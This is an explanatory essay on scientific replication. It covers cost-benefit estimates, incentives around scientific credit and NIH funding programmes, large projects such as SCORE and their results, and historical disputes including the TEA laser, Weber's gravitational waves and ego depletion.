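The return rises to 1.36 times that of new research for a paper likely to receive 200 citations, with a 20% chance of being unreliable. At 600 citations and a one-in-three chance, it is nearly 8 times. If the replication in the 200-citation case is delayed until six years after publication, its return falls to 29% below that of new research, because many of the people it could have warned have already used the result. IFP concludes that about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds each year would be worth replicating. That would cost $675 million, or about 1.4% of the agency's annual budget.

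These figures are rough. The 11% comes from 110 reports in which researchers reanalysed papers from economics and political science, mostly with the original data, and biomedical experiments may well be less reliable. The savings also include only wasted research. A false result that leads doctors to harm patients would do far more damage, so IFP probably undervalues replications of clinical studies. But most of the conclusion still holds. The return is about fifty times higher for an influential, doubtful paper than for an ordinary one, so the choice of paper matters more than the exact error rate.

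### Credit for being first

Scientists are rewarded partly with reputation, and most of it goes to whoever announces a discovery first. The philosopher Felipe Romero argued in 2017 that this rule discourages replication. A scientist who replicates a study may confirm a discovery already credited to someone else, or refute it without adding a new one. Either way, she could usually have gained more credit by spending the time on her own project.

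Remco Heesen, another philosopher, argued in 2018 that the same rewards also make original work less reliable. A scientist who spends longer checking her results before publishing them publishes less and risks someone else publishing first, while the benefit of her care goes mainly to other people. Heesen modeled this tradeoff mathematically and concluded that scientists who seek credit will tend to publish too soon, even if none of them is dishonest.

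The low replication rate makes this worse. In a hypothetical example, a scientist can publish either four quick papers a year, half of them wrong, or two careful ones, a tenth of them wrong. Each paper earns 1 unit of credit, but a wrong one loses 10 if a replication exposes it. If researchers try to replicate 1% of papers, the quick strategy earns an average of 3.8 units a year and the careful one 1.98. The careful strategy earns more only if they try to replicate more than one paper in nine. No field where researchers have counted has a replication rate close to that.

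Heesen's argument has limits. Scientists also care about being right, and in a small field a reputation for carelessness can spread without any published replication. Philosophers before Heesen had pointed out that competition for credit also helps science by encouraging scientists to share results quickly and to spread out over different approaches.

In a 2018 paper, Romero compared several options for who should replicate studies. Original researchers could repeat their own work, but they have a stake in the outcome. Those who use a result have a better reason to test it, but they seldom publish failures. Students could replicate studies as part of their training. Large groups of volunteers could pool their laboratories, but this depends on goodwill that may not last. Romero proposed making confirmation a separate career, with its own posts and rewards, so that a researcher's promotion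 wouldn't depend on whether a replication succeeded.

Romero's scheme would solve the problem of the 30 users by paying someone to do what none of them would do alone. But full-time replicators might have lower status than discoverers, who could then dismiss a failed replication as poor work, as people explained away the failures to repeat Schön's results. Replicators might also lack the skill that comes from working on one kind of experiment for years. The scheme would probably work best for methods that many laboratories already use.

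### Choosing what to replicate

Peder Isager and colleagues have proposed a formal way to choose which claims to replicate. In their model, the value of a replication depends on how important the claim is, how uncertain it is, and how much a replication could reduce that uncertainty. The replicator then weighs this value against the resources the replication would take. By this reasoning, a claim with 20 users and a 50% chance of being false should come before one with 100 users and a 5% chance, because the expected number of users relying on a false claim is 10 for the first and 5 for the second. A replication that would repeat a serious flaw in the original design has little value, however important the claim.

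None of these quantities is easy to measure. Isager's team has tried using citations per year as a measure of importance and sample size as a measure of uncertainty, since small studies are less certain. A computer can rank thousands of papers this way in minutes. But citations are a poor measure of how many people rely on a result, and a study with a large sample can still contain invented data. The insurance study would have seemed an unlikely candidate for replication because of its sample size. The ranking is more useful for drawing up a shortlist for specialists to read.

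In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020), Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer argued that scientists can largely let the community's interest determine which findings to replicate. They simulated a scientific community in which researchers either replicated every finding before publishing it, or published first and left others to replicate the findings that attracted enough interest. The second policy produced knowledge at a lower cost because researchers didn't spend money replicating findings that interested few others.

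An example in the invented units from earlier shows why. If 10 claims out of 100 have 30 users each and the other 90 have one each, replicating all 100 takes 600 units and saves 195. Replicating only the popular 10 takes 60 and saves 150. The second policy leaves more false claims in journals, but hardly anyone relies on them.

Letting scientists' interest decide what gets replicated works only if the replication comes soon after the interest and people take notice of it. The replication of the signature study came eight years later, after governments had taken up the idea. Scientists may also overlook a result that matters mainly to officials or doctors, who use research but rarely cite it. A researcher may average 50 obscure studies in a review without checking whether any one was sound, and the average can influence policy even though no single study attracted attention.

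Waiting to replicate a finding until it attracts interest therefore makes most sense if researchers label unreplicated findings as provisional. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's argument supports publishing findings before anyone has replicated them, but not treating publication as proof.

### Who pays for replications?

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to de Bruïne. In 2016 it set aside €3 million over three years, about four years after the psychologist Daniël Lakens, by his own account, first suggested the idea (Lakens 2016). In December 2025 another 27 applicants received €5.2 million, an average of about €190,000 each, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). Their subjects include honesty in different societies and the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle.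 Researchers who had worked on such projects warned in *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (2024) that a replicator often has to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its protocol.

At his 2025 confirmation hearing for US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested that at least 20% of the NIH budget should go to replication. That would be almost $10 billion a year, nearly 15 times what IFP thinks the agency could usefully spend on it.

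The program NIH had set up by then was far smaller. From 2024, scientists with NIH grants could propose a study for a commercial laboratory to repeat, at up to $50,000 per study. Applicants had to supply the methods and materials, so in practice they could nominate only their own work, according to Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH*. IFP points out that scientists are unlikely to nominate the results they have most reason to doubt. As SPARC's *Webinar* notice explained, NIH also promised not to make results public without consent, so a failed replication could stay private, as it did for the laboratories that tried to repeat Schön's work. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists eight replication projects by one contractor among the results of the agency's earlier efforts.

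Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of NIH in 2025, wants scientists to nominate key findings and apply for grants to replicate them. In a January 2026 interview that Taubes (2026) quotes in *If Most Research Publications are Just Wrong, is that a Disaster?*, he said that nobody could replicate every paper and that he did not want the government to decide which ideas to test. He also proposed a journal for replications and negative findings, and mentioned that he had a drawer full of failed hypotheses. Such a journal would help get failed replications reported if people sent their work to it, but a student who can't replicate a result and thinks she made a mistake still has little reason to write it up.

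NIH has also begun paying for nominations. In May 2026 it announced the winners of a Replication Prize, which gives $5,000 for identifying research that needs replication and $50,000 for showing how to replicate it well. Scott Handley of Washington University in St. Louis won one of the $5,000 awards, according to WashU (2026), for nominating a study of gut microbes in children with Crohn's disease that had been cited 1,800 times. The study recorded which treatments the children received but never tested whether the treatments affected the microbes. By IFP's reasoning, a study with that many citations may be a late choice, since much of the work it influenced is already finished.

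In May 2026 the agency put its largest plan, a five-year programme, to an advisory council for a vote. NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026) budgets $161.7 million, including $74.4 million that would go to four replication centres. Most of the rest would pay for training, coordination and experiments with incentives, such as new criteria for promotion. An earlier version assigned $100 million to the centres, but council members asked for more attention to the quality of original research and to scientists' incentives. The change fits Heesen's argument, since replication alone can't do much about the pressure to publish too soon.

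At IFP's price of $75,000 each, the centres could pay for fewer than 1,000 replications over the five years, even if they spent all their money on them. Scientists with NIH funding would publish about 650,000 papers in that time, so the centres would replicate at most 0.15% of them, close to the rates in education and economics. The choice of studies would therefore matter a great deal. Under the plan, the wider scientific community would suggest studies, a committee of outside experts would judge the proposals, and NIH would take part in the final selection. The centres would spend the first year planning and start replicating in the second, with some projects starting as late as the fifth.

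## What do large replication projects find?

Replicating one study tests one claim. To estimate how many of a field's published claims would hold up, researchers have to replicate a sample of them, which takes many laboratories and several years.

Psychologists were the first to repeat studies on a large scale. Brian Nosek, a co-founder of the Center for Open Science, coordinated about 270 researchers who repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. His group reported in 2015 that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and that the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. The 36% came from one year of three journals, though people often quoted it as if it described all of psychology.

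The broadest evidence now comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for it because it wanted automatic ways to estimate how far to trust a research claim. Testing those methods required knowing which claims held up. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

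### From 3,900 papers to 164

The SCORE team started with 3,900 papers from 62 well-known journals in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. It chose the papers at random, with the journals and the years from 2009 to 2018 evenly represented. Each paper had to make a positive claim that a statistical test supported.

The team made 1,500 of these papers available for replication. Volunteers started work on 198 and finished 164, as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports. The selection was not random, because a replication could go ahead only if researchers with the right skills wanted to do it and could afford to. Psychology supplied 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed replications, probably because a short experiment is easier to repeat than a long study of schools.

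Each group of volunteers wrote a plan before starting. An independent editor sent the plan to referees, who included an original author if one was willing. The group then registered the approved plan publicly. Refereeing a plan can do more good than refereeing a finished study, since the referees can still fix a bad design. An original author who approved the plan will also find it harder to dismiss the plan after seeing the result.

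The referees judged whether each plan was a "good faith" test of the claim. Such a test sometimes required changing the original method to suit a new time or place. The volunteers collected new data for 98 of the papers and found existing data that the original authors had not used for the other 66.

### Half the papers, and smaller effects

Of 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, so the team also calculated a rate that counted every paper equally. If two of a paper's three claims replicated, it counted as two thirds of a success. By this method, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

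The effects were also smaller in the replications. The team converted as many results as it could to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Part of this drop would occur even if every effect were real and every researcher honest. The original studies had a median of 206 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the study has about a 30% chance of getting a significant result, and only by overestimating the effect. A journal that published only the significant results would report an average correlation of about 0.18, nearly twice the true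 one, and a replication would usually find a smaller correlation than the one published.

SCORE selected only positive claims, but this probably added little to the problem. When the team recorded every result for the main claims in 200 of the papers, about 90% were significant. Most of the selection therefore happened before SCORE began, when researchers decided what to submit and journals decided what to publish.

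Overestimates in the original studies also make the replications less conclusive than they look. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but a study with the median sample of 545 has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the replications that found nothing may therefore have missed a real but small effect.

### Thirteen ways to count a success

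Suppose an original study finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10. The replication is statistically significant and in the same direction, so it succeeded by SCORE's main measure. Its 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. The original 0.25 is well outside this range, so the replication failed by another measure.

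The SCORE team applied thirteen measures of replication success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect lay within the replication's confidence interval. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which is not an independent test.

The best measure depends on how the result will be used. A psychologist testing whether a theory predicts the right direction may be satisfied with an effect of 0.10, but a school deciding whether to pay for a programme should care that the benefit is less than half what the original paper reported. When SCORE asked researchers to judge whether a study had replicated, their answers nearly always matched statistical significance. The 49% therefore fairly reflects how scientists use the word "replicated", but it doesn't measure how accurate the published numbers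 are.

### Cells and mice

Large projects in biology have found similar problems. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in *eLife* in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. The papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details, and the authors gave no help or did not reply for about a third of them.

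When the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Errington's team judged results by five measures, and 40% of the positive effects succeeded on at least three. Of the 15 original results that showed no effect, 12 replicated. The positive results may have replicated less often partly because journals had selected them for being striking.

The cancer project chose famous papers, but the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, sampled experiments by Brazilian laboratories that used one of three common methods. One method measures cell survival, another measures gene activity, and the third tests anxiety in rodents by placing them in a raised, cross-shaped maze with two open arms, which anxious animals tend to avoid. More than 50 research groups took part, and the organizers tried to have several laboratories repeat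 each experiment. For the 47 experiments with usable replications, the success rate ranged from 15% to 45%, depending on which of five measures of success was used. The original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications.

These rates don't show whether Brazilian biology replicates better or worse than cancer research or social science. The projects sampled different kinds of papers and counted success differently, and volunteers may fail to replicate a result because they lack experience with the method. But in all the projects, the replications found smaller effects than the original studies.

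### What could produce a rate of 55%?

In a simple example of how a replication rate arises, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Their studies have a statistical power of 60%, so they detect 120 of the 200 true effects. The other 800 hypotheses are false, but 5% of them, or 40, produce a significant result by chance. Journals publish only the 160 significant results. A quarter of the published claims are therefore false, although only 5% of the false hypotheses passed the test.

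Other researchers then replicate all 160 claims with 90% power. They confirm 108 of the 120 true claims. Each false claim has a 5% chance of producing another significant result, but half of such results would point in the opposite direction, so only about one of the 40 false claims appears to replicate. In total, 109 of the 160 claims, or 68%, appear to replicate.

An original study of 206 people has 30% power if the true correlation is 0.10. At that power, researchers detect only 60 true effects and still get 40 false positives. Replications then confirm 54 of the true effects and one of the false positives, or 55 of the 100 claims.

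That is almost exactly SCORE's rate for claims. Other changes to the example give the same rate, so the match doesn't show that the original studies were too small.

| Change to the example | True claims published | False claims published | Successful replications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 40 | 109 of 160 | 68% |
| Original studies have 30% power | 60 | 40 | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Researchers try several analyses, which doubles the false-positive rate to 10% | 120 | 80 | 110 of 200 | 55% |
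| Replications detect only 72.5% of true effects | 120 | 40 | 88 of 160 | 55% |

A replication rate of 55% could result from weak original studies, overly flexible analysis, or replications that miss true effects, and in practice several of these causes probably operate at once. Larger samples would help with weak studies, and stricter rules would help with flexible analysis. If the replications are at fault, the original researchers may not need to change anything. The share of published claims that are false also depends on the cause. It is 40% if the original studies are weak or the analysis is too flexible, but still only 25% if the replications miss true effects.

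For 9.7% of papers in SCORE, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction to the original. In the example, at most about 1% of replications would do so, and only 2.5% would even if every original claim were false. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of these reversals. Some effects may differ between populations, or a flaw in one of the two studies may have pushed its result the wrong way. In very large datasets, even a slight bias can be statistically significant.

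### A retracted success

If small samples and flexible analysis cause replications to fail, better methods should raise the replication rate. In the example, if the original studies and the replications both had 95% power, about 182 of 230 replications would succeed, or 79%.

In November 2023 a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, appeared to show that new findings can replicate at a high rate. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated one another's work, using large samples, public materials and plans registered in advance. John Protzko and his co-authors, who included Brian Nosek, reported that 86% of the replications succeeded.

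The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had pointed out that the individual experiments had registered plans but the central analysis of replicability did not, although the authors had said it did. The project had also begun with a different main question, whether effects get weaker each time someone repeats an experiment. The editors concluded that the authors had chosen some measures and analyses after they knew the data. The authors admitted that their statement about registration was false but disputed other criticisms.

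The study also had no comparison group of laboratories using their usual methods. Even without the problems that led to the retraction, it could not have shown that the recommended practices caused the high replication rate, since the laboratories might have picked effects that were easy to replicate. Large samples and registered plans may well help, as the example suggests, but this paper is no longer evidence that they do.

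### The same data again

A replication may fail because the original paper contains a mistake or a fragile analysis. SCORE looked for these problems separately by reanalyzing the original data.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to obtain the data behind 600 papers. The data were already available or were supplied on request for only 144 papers (24%). For 38 others, the team could rebuild the dataset from its sources, such as a public census. Analysts then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers. About 54% came out exactly as published, and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the reported effect or within 0.05 of the reported p-value.

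According to the Center for Open Science, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately when their authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% did when analysts had to rebuild the data themselves. Many of those failures may be due more to how the data was described than to a problem with the result. For example, an author might write that she "excluded incomplete records", which could be done in several ways, and an analyst who guesses the wrong one will get a different number.

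Researchers managed to verify about 105 of the 600 papers, or 17.5%. The others may be correct, but nobody outside the original teams could easily check them.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) gave the data from 100 studies to 457 analysts. At least five analysts worked independently on each study, and each chose what seemed the best way to test one of its claims. Of their 504 analyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

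Agreement was much weaker on the size of the effect. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half agreed in 80. Analysts who rated their own statistical skill more highly were no more likely to match the published result. Experiments were more robust than studies that only observed people, probably because an experiment leaves fewer choices about what to adjust for.

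The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.43. We would expect this if the original researchers had favoured analyses that gave stronger results. But the analysts might have been biased too, since a different result is more interesting than a confirmation. They could also read the original paper, which may have led some of them to use similar methods. The team had already removed studies whose results it could not reproduce, so a random sample of papers might do worse.

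A direct replication would not reveal this kind of fragility. If a result depends on excluding people over 65, replications that also exclude them may succeed every time. Aczel's team therefore suggests combining the two checks by running several analyses on each new dataset to see whether the same choices matter again.

### When journals require the data

Another *Nature* paper from April 2026, separate from SCORE, suggests how much better reproduction works when journals require authors to post their data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues re-examined 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, all from journals with this requirement. Most of these journals employ a data editor to check the data and code.

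Many of the teams met at one-day events called replication games. About three weeks beforehand, each team of three to five researchers received a shortlist of papers in its subfield and chose one. The organizers told them to test the claims, not to try to disprove them. The teams reproduced the published results about 85% of the time.

They then changed the analyses in ways they considered reasonable. Of the originally significant results, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The median effect was 99% of its published size, so many results that lost significance were probably already close to the significance threshold. The published test statistics also bunched just above that threshold, while those from the new analyses did not. Brodeur's team takes the bunching as strong evidence that significant results were more likely to be published.

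More experienced teams found less robustness. They may have been better at spotting weak points. If so, the 72% would have been lower if an equally skilled team had checked every paper. The articles were not a random sample, and the project team describes its reproduction rate as a possible upper bound for the two fields.

Some teams added new data, such as a more recent round of a survey, and 87% of the significant results then held up. This figure is not directly comparable with SCORE's much lower 49%. The teams could add data only where suitable data already existed, and a new analysis that includes the original data is not an independent check. For that reason, SCORE left 27 replications that mixed old and new data out of its main results.

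### Can anyone tell in advance?

SCORE was originally meant to predict which claims would replicate. A good forecast would cost much less than a replication and could help a funder decide which claims to replicate first.

Two groups collected forecasts from people. In the repliCATS project, small groups read a claim, discussed it in a structured way and then estimated the chance that it would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts on the outcomes. A contract might pay $1 if a claim replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. The Center for Open Science reports that repliCATS was 76% accurate and Replication Markets 78%. Since about half the papers replicated, guessing would have been right about half the time. But both figures are based on whichever measure of accuracy made the method look best, so they may somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts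 were.

Suppose 50 of 100 claims would replicate and forecasters correctly judge 78% of each kind. They would label 50 claims doubtful, of which 39 would fail to replicate and 11 would succeed. A funder choosing claims to test could sensibly start with those 50. But a reader who discarded them would lose 11 claims that would replicate, and 11 of the remaining 50 would still fail.

Automatic systems did worse at predicting which claims would replicate. Three teams built such systems, one of which used a market whose traders were all computer programs. None predicted consistently well, although earlier studies had been more encouraging. The systems came from a programme that began in 2019, so their results may not apply to newer ones.

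SCORE found only weak relationships between its different measures of credibility, so passing one check is weak evidence that a paper will pass another. For example, a paper whose numbers reproduce may still fail to replicate. Careful data handling prevents some errors, but it does little to guard against a false finding that arose by chance in a small sample.

### Reading a replication rate

SCORE's 49% applies most directly to the 164 papers that volunteers could replicate. All of them reported positive, quantitative results in well-known journals. The rate may not apply to obscure journals, to qualitative research or to findings that something has no effect. We also can't tell whether the studies that were too expensive to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

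SCORE examined papers from 2009 to 2018, and journals have changed since then. Miske and colleagues found that 27% of the 62 journals in their sample required authors to share data in 2018, and 52% did by mid-2025. These requirements should make results easier to reproduce, but SCORE did not test whether newer findings also replicate more often.

Comparisons between fields are weaker still, because the differences between the six fields were no larger than chance could easily produce. Education had the highest replication rate, at 63%, and economics the lowest, at 42.5%, but the education figure rests on 13 papers, and two more failures would have lowered it to about 48%. A field can also do well on one check and badly on another. Despite their field's high replication rate, education researchers were the least likely to share their data, which the team could obtain for only about 3% of education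 papers.

Even a perfectly representative replication rate would not show which of the claims that failed to replicate are false. In the original version of the example with 1,000 hypotheses, 51 of the 160 replications fail, and 12 of those 51 claims are true. If the replications detect only 72.5% of true effects, 72 fail, and 33 of those claims, nearly half, are true. Judging whether a particular claim is one of the 33 requires knowing how the two studies differed and how well each was done, and the original authors and the replicators often disagree about both.

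## When a replication fails, who decides what the failure means?

In 1971, laboratories across Britain were trying to build a new kind of laser, and several attempts failed. Nobody concluded that the laser was impossible, because a Canadian defence laboratory already had one. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins visited the seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and asked how they had learned what they knew about building it.

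The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") makes its beam in carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Electricity passing through gas at that pressure tends to collapse into a spark, so the builder has to send a very short pulse evenly across the gas. The equipment cost at most £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The Canadians had published a description in 1970 and many papers followed, yet Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Talking to a person who knew all the details but had never built the laser didn't help.

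Secrecy was part of the reason. Laboratories competed, and one scientist admitted to Collins that he told visitors the truth but "not the whole truth". Builders also left out details that they didn't know mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. Circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are, so someone working from a correct diagram would put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work.

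*Tacit knowledge*, a term from Michael Polanyi, is skill that an experimenter has but cannot fully write down. Some of it can be written down once somebody notices it, as with the length of the wire. Experts can also be wrong about what their own success depends on. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely, which one British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

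One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. Their failure was no evidence against the laser, because success was easy to recognize. Collins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, said that a TEA laser could vaporize concrete and that there was never any doubt about when one was working. Builders whose lasers failed knew the fault was in their own equipment or technique.

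Sometimes it takes much longer to find out that a failed replication was due to missing skill. Physicists in Moscow reported that their sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than anyone in the West could achieve. A Western group took about 20 years to match them, and succeeded only after scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other's laboratories. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and nobody could describe exactly how to do it. But here too, success was easy to recognize. A poor support absorbs energy and shortens the vibration, so the group whose crystal vibrated longest probably had the best technique.

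### The experimenter's regress

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was looking for gravitational waves, which nobody had ever detected. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space send out these waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber hung up solid aluminium cylinders, about two metres long and one metre across, and fixed crystals around them that turned vibrations into electrical signals. The random motion of the aluminium atoms also made each cylinder vibrate, by less than the width of a proton, and Weber expected the effect of a wave to be not much larger.

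He therefore looked for moments when two distant cylinders jumped at once. In 1969 he reported such coincidences between Maryland and a laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) reports 17 in three months, while APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* gives about two dozen in 81 days. A year later he claimed 311 in seven months, mostly from the direction of the centre of the galaxy. To estimate how many were accidents, he shifted one recording in time against the other and counted again. The shift should eliminate real coincidences but leave accidental ones about as common.

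Weber reported detecting about 1,000 times more gravitational waves than theory allowed. Other physicists took him seriously anyway. One of them, James Levine, later said that the pattern in the signals' direction persuaded him and others to try to replicate the result. By 1975 six other groups had looked for the waves and found nothing.

Those six results counted against Weber only if the six detectors were good. A good detector would register strong gravitational waves if they were reaching the Earth, and nothing if they weren't. So physicists couldn't judge a detector by its results without already knowing whether the waves were arriving, which they had built the detectors to find out. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. Laser builders could escape it because they could test a laser by pointing it at some concrete.

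A supporter of Weber could say that the other groups lacked his skill, just as the British laboratories had lacked the Canadians' skill. The groups also had not copied his equipment exactly. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's later account, says that the detectors differed in materials, electronics and statistical methods, and that Weber's own critics found fault with five of the six replications.

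Collins interviewed the scientists between 1972 and 1975 and asked how they decided whose experiment to believe. Some of their reasons had little to do with physics, such as the experimenter's personality and nationality, the prestige of his university, and whether he worked in industry. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter, and that people settled it partly by other means. In his account, the decisive figure was Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, who attacked Weber's claims so forcefully that others began to treat the scattered negative results as conclusive. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting that they had found nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

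### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes on the history and philosophy of science, thinks the evidence justified rejecting Weber's claim. His Nautilus essay on the episode, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, starts with the critics' cross-checks. They exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They also calibrated their detectors by giving the cylinders small pushes of known energy, which the detectors picked up. Weber's method of analysis missed such pushes, whether he or his critics applied it. Weber still thought his method was better at finding real waves, so the critics used it on their own data, and still found nothing.

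Critics also found mistakes in Weber's work. An error in one of his programs, which he admitted, had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between his detector's recordings and another laboratory's, but the two sets of recordings turned out to have been made four hours apart. His method would therefore presumably produce coincidences from any pair of recordings.

Critics suspected that Weber had adjusted his analysis until a signal appeared. One physicist, repeating a common opinion rather than something he had seen, told Collins that Weber had twelve ways of combining the data and twenty thresholds for what counted as a jump. If those 240 combinations were unrelated, pure noise would have about a 28% chance of producing at least one excess of three standard deviations. The real chance would be lower because the combinations overlap. Weber replied in 1976 with data showing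 an excess at every threshold he tried, and Franklin found no published attempt to answer him.

Collins also objected to the calibration, because an electrical push on one end of a cylinder may not affect it the same way as a wave passing through the whole of it. He says on his page about this research that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the test. Instead, Weber accepted it and argued that real waves must last longer than the test pulses. This was possible, but it was an extra assumption made to save the claim, and it did not explain the coincidences from recordings made four hours apart.

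Collins and Franklin relied on different evidence. Collins used his interviews, in which scientists admitted doubts and prejudices that they would never have published. Franklin mostly used the published papers, which contain the technical arguments. Both kinds can mislead. A paper may leave out what really persuaded its author, and a physicist who mentions a rival's nationality in an interview may still have been persuaded by the calibration. Feiten similarly argues that scientists' use of non-scientific criteria doesn't show that they had no scientific ones. Garwin's importance is also hard to see in print. Franklin and Collins, who by 2016 were writing about their disagreement together, report that the published discussion of gravitational waves at a 1974 conference runs to 56 pages and gives his experiment one short paragraph.

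Collins denies ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Much of the dispute is easier to follow if we separate why physicists stopped believing Weber when they did from whether they had good reason to. Collins's interviews are good evidence on the first question, and Garwin may well have made them stop sooner. Franklin has the better case on the second, because the calibration and the four-hour mistake would have counted against Weber even if Garwin had behaved more politely.

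Franklin also thinks the case is unusual, since physicists can normally test an instrument on something they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which splits light into its colours. If it shows hydrogen's well-known pattern of lines, physicists have good reason to trust what it shows for an unknown substance.

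### Hidden differences in psychology

Psychologists rarely have anything as dependable as the hydrogen lines. When a replication fails, the original authors often say that the new participants, setting or procedure differed in some way that mattered, a difference psychologists call a *hidden moderator*. Hidden moderators can exist, as the laser's wire shows, but a defence that can explain away any failure also protects false claims. The defence can be tested only if its supporters name the difference and someone repeats the study without it.

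Researchers have disputed *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control works like a limited supply that people use up. Roy Baumeister and three colleagues reported the effect in 1998. In one experiment, with 67 participants, people who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed chocolate kept going for about 19. A 2010 review of 198 tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and a large group of colleagues published a replication from 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

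Hagger's team had consulted Baumeister about the procedure beforehand. Afterwards he and Kathleen Vohs objected that it had left out an essential step. In the older version of the task, people first spent several minutes crossing out every letter "e" in a text, which formed a habit they then had to resist under a new rule. The computer version started with the difficult rule, so Baumeister and Vohs thought it had never used up anyone's self-control.

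Vohs then led her own replication, published in 2021. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures that her team had chosen as good tests of the idea. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again not statistically significant. When the team included people its plan had excluded, the effect was 0.08, which was significant, so a very small effect may exist. But reliably detecting an effect of 0.06 would take nearly 9,000 participants, so the radish experiment could not have done it.

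*Many Labs 5*, which Charles Ebersole and colleagues published in 2020, tested the same defence on ten findings. It grew out of the project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. In 2016 Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues pointed out that about 60% of those replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15% when they hadn't. Bad plans may have caused the failures, or authors with shaky findings may have been less willing to endorse any plan.

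Ebersole's team took ten studies whose original authors had raised concerns before the first replication. Only one of those replications had been statistically significant. The team revised each plan and had experts review it. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the revised versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. If poor plans had been the problem, the revised versions should have found much larger effects. But the expert advice made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

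Differences between populations explain few failed replications. *Many Labs 2*, by Richard Klein and colleagues (2018), tested 28 findings on 125 groups of people in 36 countries and territories. An effect that existed in some places but not others should have varied a good deal in size from group to group. Among the findings that came out near zero overall, only one varied more than chance would explain. Most of the effects that did vary were large ones that had replicated.

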